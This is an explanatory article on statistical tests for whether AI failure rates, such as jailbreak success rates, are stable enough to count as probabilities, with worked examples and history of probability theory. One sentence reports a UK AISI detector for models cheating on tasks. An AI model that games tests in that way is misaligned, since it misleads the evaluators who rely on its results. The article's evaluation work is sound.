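# Statistical tests for whether AI failure rates are stable enough to be treated as probabilities

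## What a failure rate measures and how it can be unstable

An AI system's failure rate is the number of times it broke a stated rule divided by the number of trials. Developers and outside evaluators publish such rates for many kinds of behaviour, from inventing facts to helping with a harmful request. One much-studied kind is the jailbreak, in which a user gets a system to comply with a request it should refuse. A failure rate can serve as a forecast only if the chance of failure holds steady from one use to the next, or at least varies in the tests as it varies in use. Readers tend to assume this when they take 20 failures in 1,000 tests to mean a 2% chance of failure the next time someone uses the system. Statistical tests can check the assumption.

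### From prompt to verdict

An attempt consists of one input to an AI system, one response and one verdict on that response. For a chatbot, the input is the prompt, which includes the user's text and any hidden instructions from the company that runs the service. A large language model (LLM) breaks this text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software around the model picks one of these tokens, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the response is complete. A judge then decides whether the response is a failure. The judge may be a person, a simple rule such as a search for certain phrases, or another language model.

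The first source of randomness is the selection of tokens. The temperature setting controls how often the software selects a less probable token instead of the most probable one. At any temperature above zero, the same prompt can produce many different responses. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, describe each response as a random draw from a probability distribution over all possible responses, determined by the model, its settings and the prompt. Developers want this randomness because it keeps the text from becoming repetitive.

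A model's responses can differ even at temperature zero, where the software always takes the most probable token and so should give the same response every time. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, describes sending one harmless question about the physicist Richard Feynman to an open model 1,000 times at temperature zero and getting 80 different responses. All 1,000 began with the same 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

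The cause lies in the servers. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the sum of a long list of numbers depends slightly on the order of addition. Servers process many users' requests together in batches, and the size of the batch, which depends on how busy the server is, changes that order. When two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny numerical difference can change which one is picked, and the texts differ from that point on. When the company rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the results, all 1,000 responses were identical. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) traces other differences to the reuse of stored calculations from earlier requests, even when the server handles one request at a time. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that fixing the seed of the random number generator, a common precaution, controls the random choice of tokens but does not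 prevent these effects.

A model can word its response differently without changing its behaviour, but automatic scoring may still give the two responses different verdicts. In *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, Kadadekar (2026) gave the same prompts to three small models under different batch conditions and found that the safety verdict changed in 0.51% of cases. Kadadekar then read 63 of the apparent changes and accepted only 17 as real changes in behaviour, which lowered the estimate to about 0.16%. In most of the others, the model had refused both times in different words and the automatic scoring had treated the two refusals differently. The scoring therefore produced more of the apparent instability than the servers did. The servers still caused some real changes, since on 55 prompts already suspected of being sensitive, 22 verdicts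 flipped under ordinary serving and none flipped under calculations unaffected by batch size.

When the judge is also a language model, its verdicts are subject to the same sources of chance. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) ran four model judges ten times each on identical material at temperature zero. On one benchmark, the main judge flipped 4.9% of its verdicts between runs, and the rate across the four judges ranged from 0.13% to 9.7%. The judges were choosing the better of two answers, so these rates may not apply to safety verdicts. The main judge's flips largely cancelled out in the overall ranking of models, but errors that all go in one direction would not. For example, the *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2026) from UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, used a model to detect cheating by other models and presented the resulting rates as lower bounds because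 the detector may miss cases.

### The observed rate and the quantity behind it

Once the judge has labeled each response "failure" or "no failure", an attempt looks like a Bernoulli trial, a random experiment with exactly two outcomes. With x failures in n attempts, the failure rate is x/n. That rate describes only those n attempts. The estimand is the quantity someone wants to estimate from it, such as the chance that next month's users will encounter a failure.

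Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, use a clinical trial to explain the step from a measured failure rate to a claim about failures outside the test. The share of patients who survived in the trial is a fact about those patients, but doctors care about it because they hope to infer something about other patients. The paper argues that to define a jailbreak test's estimand, the quantity it is meant to estimate, an evaluator has to specify what counts as success, what population of harmful goals the test prompts represent, and under what conditions the attacker works. Many studies don't specify all three.

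The same authors point out that the attack success rate (ASR), the most common statistic in the field, has a misleading name. It is the share of harmful goals on which an attack succeeds, not the share of attacks that succeed, and a tester may make many attempts at each goal. An ASR that allows k attempts per goal, written ASR@k, therefore estimates a different quantity from a failure rate per attempt, and usually a much larger one.

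Even with one attempt per prompt, a single percentage can stand for two things. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, separates a model's accuracy on a benchmark's fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Forecasts about use always concern the second. The best estimates of the two may be nearly equal, but the estimate for the wider population is more uncertain because it also depends on which questions the benchmark's makers happened to choose.

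### Twenty failures in 1,000 attempts

Suppose 20 of 1,000 attempts fail, a rate of 2%. The textbook way to express the uncertainty in this rate is a binomial confidence interval. The standard error is √(0.02 × 0.98 / 1,000), or about 0.44 percentage points, and 1.96 standard errors either side of 2% gives a 95% interval from 1.1% to 2.9%. The Wilson interval, a refinement that is more reliable when the rate is close to zero, runs from 1.3% to 3.1%. If testers repeated the test many times, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true probability.

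That promise holds only if there is one true probability to contain. The binomial formula assumes that the tester fixed the number of attempts in advance, that every attempt had the same chance of failing, and that no attempt affected another. Statisticians call attempts that meet the last two conditions independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d. Exchangeability and stationarity are weaker conditions. Outcomes are exchangeable if every reordering of them has the same joint probability, so the probability of a sequence depends only on how many failures it contains. They are stationary if their statistical behaviour stays the same when the observation period shifts earlier or later.

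A sequence of four attempts is enough to tell these apart. If 1 stands for a failure and 0 for anything else, the sequences 1100 and 1010 contain two failures each. The table gives the probability of each sequence under four arrangements, all with a chance of failure that averages one half over the four attempts.

- Constant chance: every attempt fails with probability 0.5, whatever happened before.
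- Prompt picked once: the tester tosses a coin to choose between a prompt that fails with probability 0.8 and one that fails with probability 0.2, and uses the chosen prompt for all four attempts.
- Repeating outcomes: the first attempt fails with probability 0.5, and each later attempt has the same outcome as the one before it with probability 0.8.
- Rising chance: the first two attempts fail with probability 0.2 and the last two with probability 0.8, independently.

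| Arrangement | 1100 | 1010 | Attempts 1 and 2 both fail | Attempts 3 and 4 both fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant chance | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Prompt picked once | 0.0256 | 0.0256 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Repeating outcomes | 0.0640 | 0.0040 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Rising chance | 0.0016 | 0.0256 | 0.04 | 0.64 |

Only the outcomes with a constant chance of failure are i.i.d. When the tester picks the prompt once, the outcomes are exchangeable because their order makes no difference to their probability. They are not independent, because a first failure makes it more likely that the coin chose the bad prompt, which raises the chance of a second failure from 0.5 to 0.68. Repeating outcomes are stationary, since any two neighbouring attempts behave like any other neighbouring pair, but they are not exchangeable, because 1100 is sixteen times as likely as 1010. When the chance of failure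 rises, the outcomes are not even stationary. Every i.i.d. sequence is exchangeable and every exchangeable sequence is stationary, but neither converse holds.

Both sequences have two failures in four attempts, so the failure count cannot distinguish these arrangements. More attempts do not always bring the average closer to the whole procedure's failure rate of 0.5. If the tester picks the prompt once and then makes a million attempts, the failure rate will settle near 0.8 or 0.2 instead. The mathematicians Richard von Mises and Bruno de Finetti disagreed about whether such a settled frequency should be called a probability.

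### Four ways the 2% can mislead

Suppose the 1,000 attempts were really 100 prompts with ten attempts each, and that all 20 failures came from two prompts that failed every time. Someone who never writes anything like those two prompts would face almost no risk, while someone who writes them daily should expect failures every day. The interval is also too narrow for predicting failures on other prompts, because the test covered only 100 prompts, two of which failed. The Wilson interval for 2 failures among 100 prompts runs from 0.6% to 7.0%.

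An average failure rate can be valid even when the rate varies between prompts. If the tester had drawn 1,000 prompts at random from the operational profile (the distribution of inputs the system receives in actual use) and tried each once, 2% would be a fair estimate of the chance of failure in a randomly chosen use, and the binomial interval would be valid. The estimate could still be far from the failure rate for any particular prompt. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) notes that the observed rate for a prompt with one attempt is either 0 or 1, so such data also cannot show how much prompts differ.

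Revealing the difference takes repeated attempts at the same prompts, often many. A prompt that fails 2% of the time has about an 82% chance of producing no failures in ten attempts, so a few attempts without a failure do not show that the probability is zero. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) builds its method on this point. With enough repeats, evaluators can divide the total variation into differences between prompts and inconsistency on the same prompt. NIST did this for two reasoning tasks on which a set of models averaged roughly 83%, and found a difference that the averages did not show. On word problems about simple tables, the models were fairly consistent on each question but did much better on some questions than on others. On formal logic questions, more of the variation came from different answers to the same question.

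The rate can also drift. Suppose the first 800 attempts produced no failures and the last 200 produced all 20, because the developer had changed the system in between. The best estimate for today's users is then 10%, and the pooled rate of 2% never applied to any user. More attempts would not help if the tester kept pooling them with the old ones. Tschisgale and Wulff argue that an average across a changing distribution depends on the period in which the researcher collected the data. Testers can detect drift by repeating the same prompts with the same settings and timestamping each run. Tschisgale and Wulff, for example, ran one physics problem ten times every three hours for about three months on one fixed version of GPT-4o. Logs of ordinary use are less reliable evidence of drift, because a change in what users ask for can also raise the failure rate.

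User groups can differ in the same way. Suppose 9 of 900 attempts in English failed (1%), and 11 of 100 attempts in another language failed (11%). The overall rate of 2% reflects the tester's mix of languages, and the rate would be about 6% on a service whose users were split evenly between the two. To find such a gap, an evaluator needs attempts labelled by group, enough attempts from the smaller groups, and matching requests across groups so that a difference in subject matter is not mistaken for a difference in treatment. The verdicts must also be comparable across groups. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that model judges can change their verdict when the same material is translated.

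Lastly, the failure rate may depend on how the tester chose the attempts. Suppose a tester pursued each of 20 harmful goals until the system failed, which took 50 attempts on average. The log again contains 20 failures in 1,000 attempts, but the ASR per goal is 100%. If the tester learned from each refusal, the chance of failure probably rose along the way, so 2% is not the chance of failure on any particular attempt. The choice of attempts can also distort comparisons, as in a published one that Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined. One jailbreak method had an ASR of 89% and the other 31%, but the first figure came from selecting the most promising of 392 responses per goal and the second from a single response. A prompt that causes a failure just 1% of the time will cause at least one in 392 independent attempts with probability 0.98.

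No statistical test can detect this from the totals. Detecting it requires the complete log in order, including unsuccessful attempts, and the rule the tester used to choose the next attempt and decide when to stop. A second set of attempts, planned in advance, provides a comparison. Such records are scarce. Chouldechova and colleagues found that published definitions of ASR are frequently ambiguous and that the code released with studies often omits the calculation. They ran new experiments for their own case study because the existing logs lacked the necessary detail.

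## When an observed frequency may be called a probability

Suppose testers run the same jailbreak test in March and again in June, with 1,000 attempts each time. The AI fails on 20 attempts (2%) in March and 60 (6%) in June. If every attempt in both months had a 4% chance of causing a failure, a gap this wide would appear in only about one pair of tests in 200,000. The testers can therefore reject a single constant chance of failure. This inference relies on the principle that an event with a very small probability will not happen, which Shafer and Vovk (2003) call Cournot's principle in *The origins and legacy of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe*.

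It is harder to say whether 2% was a probability in March, and if so, of what. Von Mises, de Finetti, reliability engineers and theorists of imprecise probability give different answers.

### Von Mises: a frequency that no gambler can beat

From 1919 onwards, Richard von Mises argued that probability belongs to long series of repeatable events, such as throws of a die or deaths among insured people. He called a suitable series a collective. Fröhlich, Derr and Williamson (2023), in *Towards a Strictly Frequentist Theory of Imprecise Probability*, restate his two axioms for an infinite sequence. Applied to failures, they are:

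- **Convergence.** If f(n) is the number of failures in the first n attempts, then f(n)/n approaches a limit p as n grows. This limit is the probability of failure.
- **Randomness.** Every infinite subsequence chosen by an allowed place selection has the same limit p.

A place selection is a rule for choosing whether to include each attempt before its outcome is known. For example, a rule might include every attempt that follows two failures in a row. In *Randomness*, Vitányi writes the rule as a function φ of the outcomes so far, and the rule includes attempt n when φ(a₁, …, aₙ₋₁) = 1.

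A system that fails on every fiftieth attempt shows why von Mises needed the randomness axiom. Its failure rate converges to 2%, so it satisfies the convergence axiom. But a bookmaker who took 2% as the chance of failure would offer odds of 49 to 1, and a gambler who had noticed the pattern would bet on every fiftieth attempt and win every time. Von Mises pointed to casinos, where no betting system beats a fair game in the long run. He made the impossibility of a winning betting system an axiom, much as physicists had done with the conservation of energy.

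Von Mises considered the probability of a single event meaningless. On his view, a 2% probability of failure can apply to a long sequence of conversations with a chatbot, but not to one particular conversation tomorrow.

Von Mises did not specify which rules his randomness axiom allowed. Erich Kamke pointed out that among all conceivable rules there is always one that picks only failures, so no sequence can pass every rule unless p is 0 or 1. Abraham Wald repaired the theory in 1937 by proving that collectives exist for any countable list of rules. In 1940 Alonzo Church proposed a specific list, the rules that a computer could carry out. Fröhlich and colleagues see no compelling reason to treat Church's list as universal. They follow von Mises in letting the list depend on the problem, provided it is fixed in advance.

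Jean Ville raised an objection in 1939 that still applies after this repair. He proved that for any countable list of place selections, there is a sequence whose failure frequency tends to one half, both overall and under every selection, yet failures never make up less than half of the attempts so far. Someone who bet one unit on failure every time at even odds would never be behind. With a fair coin this has probability zero, so a collective can violate a probability law that holds for fair coins.

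Ville's remedy was to consider every betting strategy, including those that vary the stake. He required that no allowed strategy could let a gambler who starts with a fixed sum and never goes into debt increase that sum without limit. Some modern tests of order use the same idea. A defender of von Mises can reply that Ville's sequence still has the right frequency in the long run, and that the gambler's average profit per bet shrinks to zero.

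Another difficulty is that nobody ever observes a limiting frequency. Vitányi notes that frequencies that look steady in a finite run could still oscillate forever afterwards. Vervoort (2026), in *A unified interpretation of probability*, replies that the theory does not need infinite collectives. An event only has to be repeatable under similar conditions and have a frequency that stabilises, so that more trials determine the value as precisely as anyone needs. Hájek has objected that frequentists who appeal to infinite sequences abandon observation for hypothetical worlds. Vervoort answers that convergence can be read as a practical claim about longer and longer series, and that countless experiments have confirmed this claim.

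Fröhlich and colleagues doubt that stabilisation is so universal, citing experimental evidence of frequencies that fail to settle even over very long observation periods. If stabilisation were the only requirement, the failure frequency of a system that fails on every fiftieth attempt would also count as a probability. Anyone worried about people exploiting such a pattern therefore still needs some version of the randomness axiom.

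Vervoort's treatment of sudden jumps fits the March and June tests well. If repeated measurements of a magnetic field give 0.5 tesla for a long time and then 0.7 tesla, physicists look for a change in the conditions or a fault in the instrument rather than conclude that the field never had a definite strength. By the same reasoning, the 2% failure rate under March's conditions and the 6% rate under June's may each be a probability, if the rate was stable within each month. One total per month cannot establish that. The pooled rate of 4% has a weaker claim to be a probability. If the two conditions kept recurring, selecting only the attempts made under June's conditions would give a subsequence whose failure rate had a different limit, so the whole sequence would not be a collective for any list of selection rules that included this one.

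### De Finetti: a judgement that order does not matter

Bruno de Finetti rejected attempts to ground probability in frequencies. *Data Models With Two Manifestations of Imprecision* (Fröhlich and Williamson, 2024) quotes his view that the force of the stability of frequencies as a principle is "completely illusory, and without solid foundation". Von Mises had compared probability theory to physics, where idealised laws also fit the world only approximately. According to *Reviving Frequentism* (2021), de Finetti thought the comparison failed because a physical theory that captured every relevant detail could in principle predict exactly, whereas probability theory at its best still allows large deviations from the predicted frequency.

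For de Finetti, a probability is a person's degree of belief, measured by the odds that person considers fair. Observed frequencies matter because they change that belief. Exchangeability connects the two, and de Finetti treated it as the evaluator's own judgement that the order of the attempts makes no difference.

His representation theorem covers infinite exchangeable sequences of zeros and ones. For every such sequence there is a single probability distribution μ on the numbers from 0 to 1 such that, for any n outcomes with k failures,

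P(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∫ θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dμ(θ), with the integral running from 0 to 1.

The expression inside the integral is the probability of those outcomes if every attempt independently failed with chance θ. An evaluator with exchangeable beliefs therefore reasons as if there were a constant but unknown chance θ, with μ representing their uncertainty about it. The theorem also implies that the evaluator should be certain that the failure rate will converge, and μ is their probability distribution for its limit.

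If the evaluator starts with μ spread evenly between 0 and 1, then after k failures in n attempts, their credence that the next attempt will fail is (k + 1)/(n + 2). For the March test that is 21/1,002, or about 2.1%. The evaluator can hold this credence without believing that the system contains a fixed physical chance of 2%. Each prompt might either always fail or never fail, with the evaluator unable to tell which kind will come next. The constant chance θ follows mathematically from the sole assumption that order does not matter.

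Critics object that this makes the answer depend on the evaluator's starting beliefs. An evaluator who began with a strong expectation of failure, equivalent to having already seen five failures in ten attempts, would put the probability that the next attempt fails at 25/1,010, or about 2.5%. De Finetti's followers reply that two people who both accept exchangeability, and who both start by giving some weight to every possible value of θ, will reach similar probabilities after enough attempts.

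That reply does not help if the evaluator is wrong to treat the attempts as exchangeable. An evaluator who treats all 2,000 attempts from March and June as exchangeable will estimate the probability that the next attempt fails at 81/2,002, or about 4%, and more attempts will not correct the error if the system keeps changing. De Finetti proposed a weaker judgement, partial exchangeability, which lets the evaluator treat attempts within a month as interchangeable without treating March attempts as interchangeable with June ones. Using the June attempts alone gives 61/1,002, or about 6.1%. The evaluator must still judge how much weight to give the March attempts, because the theorem does not determine it.

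Data can reveal some errors in this judgement, but no test can catch them all. *Testing exchangeability* (Ramdas, Ruf and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a sequence whose first outcome has one probability and whose later outcomes all have another. The sequence is not exchangeable, but a single attempt with a different probability can never provide reliable evidence of that. The paper also shows that a single sequence cannot distinguish a constant chance from one drawn at random once and then kept, because the outcomes look like those of a constant chance in both cases. For example, a tester might pick one prompt by tossing a coin and then use it for every attempt, and the results would not reveal that the chance of failure had been set at random.

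Evaluators can make a test's outcomes exchangeable by running its prompts in random order. This protects against some patterns within the test, but the randomization cannot include future users, so applying the result to future use still requires a judgement that the two are alike. A fixed benchmark also does not meet the theorem's requirement that the sequence could continue forever. For example, if exactly one of two prompts fails and the evaluator runs them in random order, the outcomes are exchangeable, but no mixture of constant chances can guarantee exactly one failure.

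### Reliability engineering: a chance of failure under stated use

Software reliability engineers faced a similar problem long before chatbots. Conventional programs often give the same result every time they receive the same input, so it makes little sense to ask how often a given input fails. Chance comes from the inputs, because nobody knows which ones users will supply. Engineers therefore define a program's probability of failure relative to its operational profile, which describes how often each kind of input occurs in use. In the 1990s the engineer John Musa made such profiles a standard tool of software testing.

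If requests of type i make up a share qᵢ of use and fail with probability fᵢ, the overall probability of failure is

p = q₁f₁ + q₂f₂ + … .

The same system can therefore have many failure probabilities. If it fails 1% of the time in English and 11% in another language, as in the earlier example, a rise in the second language's share of use from 10% in March to 50% in June would explain the whole increase without any change in the system. A company whose users write in that language only 2% of the time would see a failure rate of 1.2%.

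Jailbreaks need a richer description, because an attacker's resources matter as well as the request. Chouldechova and colleagues formalise the three things that they ask evaluators to specify as a probabilistic threat model for jailbreaking, a triple M = (s, 𝒟, C):

- s is the "oracle" success criterion, a function that gives the correct verdict on whether a response to a harmful prompt counts as undesirable behaviour.
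- 𝒟 is the goal distribution, a probability distribution over harmful prompts before the attacker modifies them.
- C is the set of conditions, which includes the constraints, resources and information that govern the attack and the method behind it.

The threat model, together with a rule for combining several attempts at one goal, determines an estimand, which the paper calls the attack success probability, α. With one attempt per goal and no modification of the prompt, α is the probability that a prompt drawn at random from 𝒟 produces a response that s scores as a success.

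A real judge only approximates s. If TPR is the share of true successes that the judge recognises and FPR is the share of harmless responses that it wrongly counts as successes, the expected ASR for one attempt per goal is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

This could also explain the change between March and June. Suppose that the probability α was 1% in both months and that the judge recognised 90% of true successes. If the judge's false-positive rate rose from 1% to 5%, perhaps because the developer had changed the style of the system's refusals, the expected observed rate would rise from about 1.9% to about 5.9%.

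Critics can reasonably ask where the goal distribution should come from. A telephone company can count what its customers do, but attackers hide their intentions and change their methods when a developer blocks them. A list of harmful prompts may also misrepresent the stated distribution. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published list of 160 prompts meant to violate AI companies' usage policies. They found that, of the ten prompts in the political category, one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy if answered, seven were borderline, and two were clearly permissible.

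The best reply is that a conditional probability is still useful when its conditions are explicit. If an evaluator reports failure rates separately for each type of request, a company can use its own share of each type in the formula. If attackers' goals are uncertain, the evaluator can calculate α for several plausible distributions. An evaluator who specifies no distribution still has all these problems, because the mix of prompts in the test then acts as an unstated distribution.

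### Walley and Fine: a range instead of a number

Walley and Fine (1982), in *Towards a Frequentist Theory of Upper and Lower Probability*, considered frequencies that never settle and argued that an objective view of probability does not require a single number. An event can have a lower and an upper probability, and fluctuations in its frequency can be evidence of both. In Fröhlich and colleagues' version, these are the lowest and highest values to which the running failure rate keeps returning in an infinite sequence. If the rate converges, the two values are equal and give the ordinary probability.

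Suppose months with a 2% failure rate alternated forever with equally busy months at 6%. The running rate would settle at 4%. If each month instead had ten times as many attempts as the one before, the running rate would keep swinging between about 2.4% and 5.6%. It would never approach the limit that von Mises's definition of probability requires.

To estimate the lower probability from data, Walley and Fine take the smallest value that the running rate has reached after an initial stretch of attempts. In the notation of Cuzzolin (2026), in *Statistical inference with belief functions*, the estimate after n attempts is

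min{rⱼ : k(n) ≤ j ≤ n},

where rⱼ is the failure rate over the first j attempts and k(n) is the point at which the search for a minimum begins. The starting point k(n) must grow without limit as n does, so that the erratic early rates eventually drop out. Taking the maximum instead gives the upper probability. Walley and Fine proved a counterpart of the law of large numbers for their estimator. As the number of attempts grows, the lower probability that the estimate misses by more than any chosen margin becomes negligible beside the lower probability that it falls within that margin.

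For the March and June tests, if the search starts at the end of March and the June failures are spread evenly, the running rate climbs from 2% to 4%, so the method gives that as the estimated range. June's own rate of 6% lies outside the range because every running rate in June still includes the 1,000 March attempts.

Fröhlich and Williamson explain why by distinguishing two ways data can depart from the i.i.d. model. The overall frequency may fail to settle, or it may settle even though subgroups have different rates. Walley and Fine's estimator is designed to detect the first problem, but the gap between March and June is better described as the second. *Learning Convex Sets of Probability from Data*, by Fabio Cozman and Lonnie Chrisman, extends Walley and Fine's approach to sequences in which each outcome may come from a different member of a set of distributions. Cozman and Chrisman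 calculate frequencies in the subsequences picked out by several selection rules and use the smallest frequency to bound the lower probability. With one rule selecting March and another selecting June, the corresponding range is 2% to 6%.

A simpler alternative to a range is to say that the chance was 2% and later became 6%. For most applications, Fröhlich and Williamson prefer to give each attempt a precise probability that can change, and they find it unclear what it would mean for a single attempt to have an inherently imprecise chance. They still see a use for the range as a summary of changes that nobody can model in detail. This is similar to Walley and Fine's original motive, which was to account for "poorly understood variations in chance behaviour".

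The range has the same problem with finite data as von Mises's limit, because the first 2,000 attempts do not logically constrain where the running rate will go afterwards. Fröhlich and Williamson prove a negative result about Walley and Fine's estimator, although they argue that it does not justify pessimism. Fröhlich and colleagues accept that their theory needs assumptions about randomness before anyone can use it to draw conclusions about real data. The range of 2% to 6% describes how much the rate has varied so far, and using it as a forecast requires a reason to think that future conditions will resemble those already tested.

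### The attacker as a gambler

An attacker who looks for prompts that fail more often than average closely resembles the gambler von Mises excluded. In the earlier test, two of 100 prompts failed on all ten attempts and the other 98 never failed, for an overall failure rate of 2%. If the tester runs all ten attempts at one prompt before moving on to the next, a gambler can wait until the first attempt at a prompt fails and then bet on failure in the other nine.

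The rule uses only past outcomes and the known layout of the test, so it is a place selection. It picks 18 attempts, and all of them fail. At odds of 49 to 1, which would be fair if every attempt had a 2% chance of failing, a gambler who bet one unit on failure each time would win 882 units. If the test went on forever with the same proportion of bad prompts, the selected attempts would have a failure rate of 100%, so the full sequence would not be a collective for any list of rules that included this one.

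An attacker who finds a prompt that works and then keeps using it is applying much the same rule. Von Mises defined randomness relative to a list of selection rules, so an average failure rate can be a probability for ordinary users but not for attackers. The attacker's rule exposes the differences in failure rate between prompts, while ordinary users have no rule that would do so if they choose their prompts without regard to earlier failures.

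The analogy is inexact because a place selection can only pick attempts from an existing sequence, while an attacker can also write new prompts. Suppose an evaluator draws every prompt independently from the operational profile and tries each one once. The outcomes can form a collective with a failure probability of 2%, and no rule based on past outcomes will find a subsequence with a higher failure rate. An attacker may still reach a failure rate of 60% with prompts that no ordinary user would write. This does not contradict the 2%, which describes only the evaluator's sequence.

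Attackers also have information that a classical place selection lacks. They can read the prompt and the system's earlier responses, whereas von Mises's gambler sees only a string of successes and failures. They may need only one success, so a long-run frequency may not be what matters to them. Their attacks can also change the system, if the developer notices and blocks them. In the terms of Chouldechova and colleagues, an attacker who can search, learn and try again works under different conditions C from a user who asks once. The attack success probability for one is therefore weak evidence of the probability for the other.

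## Tests of dispersion: does one probability fit every group of attempts?

Staying with one prompt helps an attacker only if failures cluster on some prompts more than they would by chance. Dispersion tests check for such clustering. The tester groups the attempts, for example by prompt or by month, and counts the failures in each group. If the counts vary more than they would under one constant probability, statisticians call the data overdispersed.

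### Lexis and the urn

These tests grew out of nineteenth-century population statistics. The Belgian statistician Adolphe Quetelet and his followers marvelled at how little the yearly numbers of marriages and crimes changed. According to Heiss's *Lexis, Wilhelm*, they asserted that the underlying probabilities were stable but offered little evidence. In the 1870s Wilhelm Lexis, a German economist and statistician, asked how much such figures would vary by chance alone.

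Lexis began with the sex ratio of newborns. He compared 816 monthly figures, from 34 Prussian districts over two years, with repeated draws from an urn holding black and white balls in the ratio 1,063 to 1,000. Sheynin (2019), in *Ladislaus von Bortkiewicz. The Theory of Population and Moral Statistics*, presents a 1904 review in which Lexis's student Bortkiewicz reports good agreement, with few exceptions. The ratio of boys to girls among children who died before the age of about five also varied like draws from an urn. At other ages, the ratio of male to female deaths often varied many times more than chance could explain, and other social statistics usually showed excess variation too.

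Lexis's method was to estimate the same variance twice. Take m groups of n attempts each, with failure rates p₁, …, pₘ and an overall rate p̂. If one probability applies throughout, the variance of a group's failure rate should be about

ε₁² = p̂(1 − p̂)/n.

The spread of the observed rates gives a second estimate,

ε₂² = Σ(pᵢ − p̂)²/(m − 1).

The Lexis ratio is Q = ε₂/ε₁, and its square, Q², is the ratio of the two variances.

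Suppose a tester tries each of 20 prompts 50 times. Ten prompts fail twice each and the other ten fail eight times each, for an overall failure rate of 100 in 1,000, or 10%. ε₁² is therefore 0.1 × 0.9/50, or 0.0018. Each prompt's rate, 4% or 16%, is six percentage points from the average, so ε₂² is 20 × 0.06²/19, or about 0.0038. The variance ratio Q² is about 2.1, and Q is about 1.45.

Lexis called the dispersion normal when Q was close to 1, supernormal when it was larger and subnormal when it was smaller. His labels for the stability of a series are reversed, so supernormal dispersion means subnormal stability. The Swedish astronomer Carl Charlier later named three arrangements of probabilities that produce these results. *The Lexis Theory* (Rietz, 2013) gives textbook definitions of the first two arrangements.

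| Scheme | Where the probability varies | Example | Dispersion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bernoulli | Nowhere | Every attempt has a 10% chance of failing | Normal |
| Poisson | Within each group, in the same way in every group | Each month the tester runs the same list of unequal prompts | Subnormal |
| Lexis | Between groups but not within them | Each group is one prompt, and the prompts differ | Supernormal |

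### Why normal dispersion proves little

Lexis divided the variation between groups into two parts. The first is chance variation around each group's own probability, and it shrinks as the groups grow. The second, which he called the physical component, comes from real differences between those probabilities and does not depend on group size. Chance variation can therefore hide the real differences when groups are small.

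In 1898 Bortkiewicz published a short book on rare events such as suicides and deaths from horse kicks. The counts fluctuated almost exactly as theory predicted for a constant probability, and he named this agreement the law of small numbers. His main formula, which Sheynin (2008), in *Bortkiewicz' Alleged Discovery*, reproduces, was

Q = √(1 + (n − 1)c²),

where the constant c reflects how much the probability varies between groups. In the 20-prompt example, c² is about 0.023. Fifty attempts per prompt give the observed Q² of 2.1, but ten attempts at prompts that differed just as much would give about 1.2 on average, and two attempts would give 1.02. The agreement that impressed Bortkiewicz would thus appear in small groups even if the probability varied considerably. He conceded in 1904 that statisticians should not therefore prefer small numbers, since the physical component is usually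 what interests them. Andrei Markov, the Russian mathematician, complained privately that Bortkiewicz had chosen "material that was pleasing to him".

Markov also raised a more basic objection to Lexis's theory in letters of 1910 to the statistician Alexander Chuprov, which Sheynin (2017) describes in *Theory of Probability. A Historical Essay*. He showed that dispersion can be normal even when the observations depend on one another. He also constructed a set of independent observations that had supernormal dispersion when grouped in one way and subnormal dispersion when grouped in another, so the test's result depends on the grouping as well as the data.

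Chuprov's own work explains the first of these results. Lexis's followers had assumed that Q averages 1 when the probability is constant. In a 1916 paper, available in English in Chuprov (2004), *Statistical Papers and Memorial Publications*, he noted that Q averages less than 1 and proved that Q² averages exactly 1, given a small correction to ε₁². Seneta (1987), in *Chuprov on finite exchangeability, expectation of ratios, and measures of association*, credits the same paper with introducing exchangeability for finite sequences.

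In any exchangeable sequence, all arrangements of a given number of failures among the attempts are equally likely. Q² averages 1 over these arrangements, whatever the number of failures. Dispersion is therefore normal on average even in the earlier example of a prompt picked once by a coin toss, where the attempts are exchangeable but not independent.

By 1914 Chuprov thought that statisticians should stop using the ratio, but Bortkiewicz strongly objected. In 1921 Chuprov wrote to a friend that Lexis's theory rested largely on "a mathematical misunderstanding". His criticism shows that a ratio near 1 does not establish a constant probability. A ratio far above 1 is still strong evidence that the attempts in different groups are not interchangeable, and modern dispersion tests rely on that inference.

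### The chi-square test

The chi-square test of homogeneity asks whether the differences between groups are too large for one shared probability. If group i has nᵢ attempts and xᵢ failures, the statistic is

X² = Σ (xᵢ − nᵢp̂)² / [nᵢp̂(1 − p̂)].

Each term is the squared gap between observed and expected failures, divided by the binomial variance. In the example, the expected count is five failures per prompt, and every prompt's count differs from it by three. The binomial variance is 50 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 4.5, so each prompt contributes 9/4.5 = 2, and the 20 prompts give X² = 40.

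If all the prompts have the same failure probability, X² approximately follows a chi-square distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom. Here that is 19, one fewer than the number of prompts, because the tester estimated the shared rate from the same data. A variable with this distribution averages 19 and exceeds 40 about 0.3% of the time, so the p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if the hypothesis is true, is about 0.003. For groups of equal size, X² is the variance ratio multiplied by m − 1, so the test is Lexis's comparison plus a distribution for calculating the p-value.

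The approximation requires enough expected failures in each group, and a common rule of thumb is at least five. Smyth points out that the average value of X² depends only on the mean and variance of the counts, so the statistic is fairly robust to wrong assumptions about the rest of their distribution.

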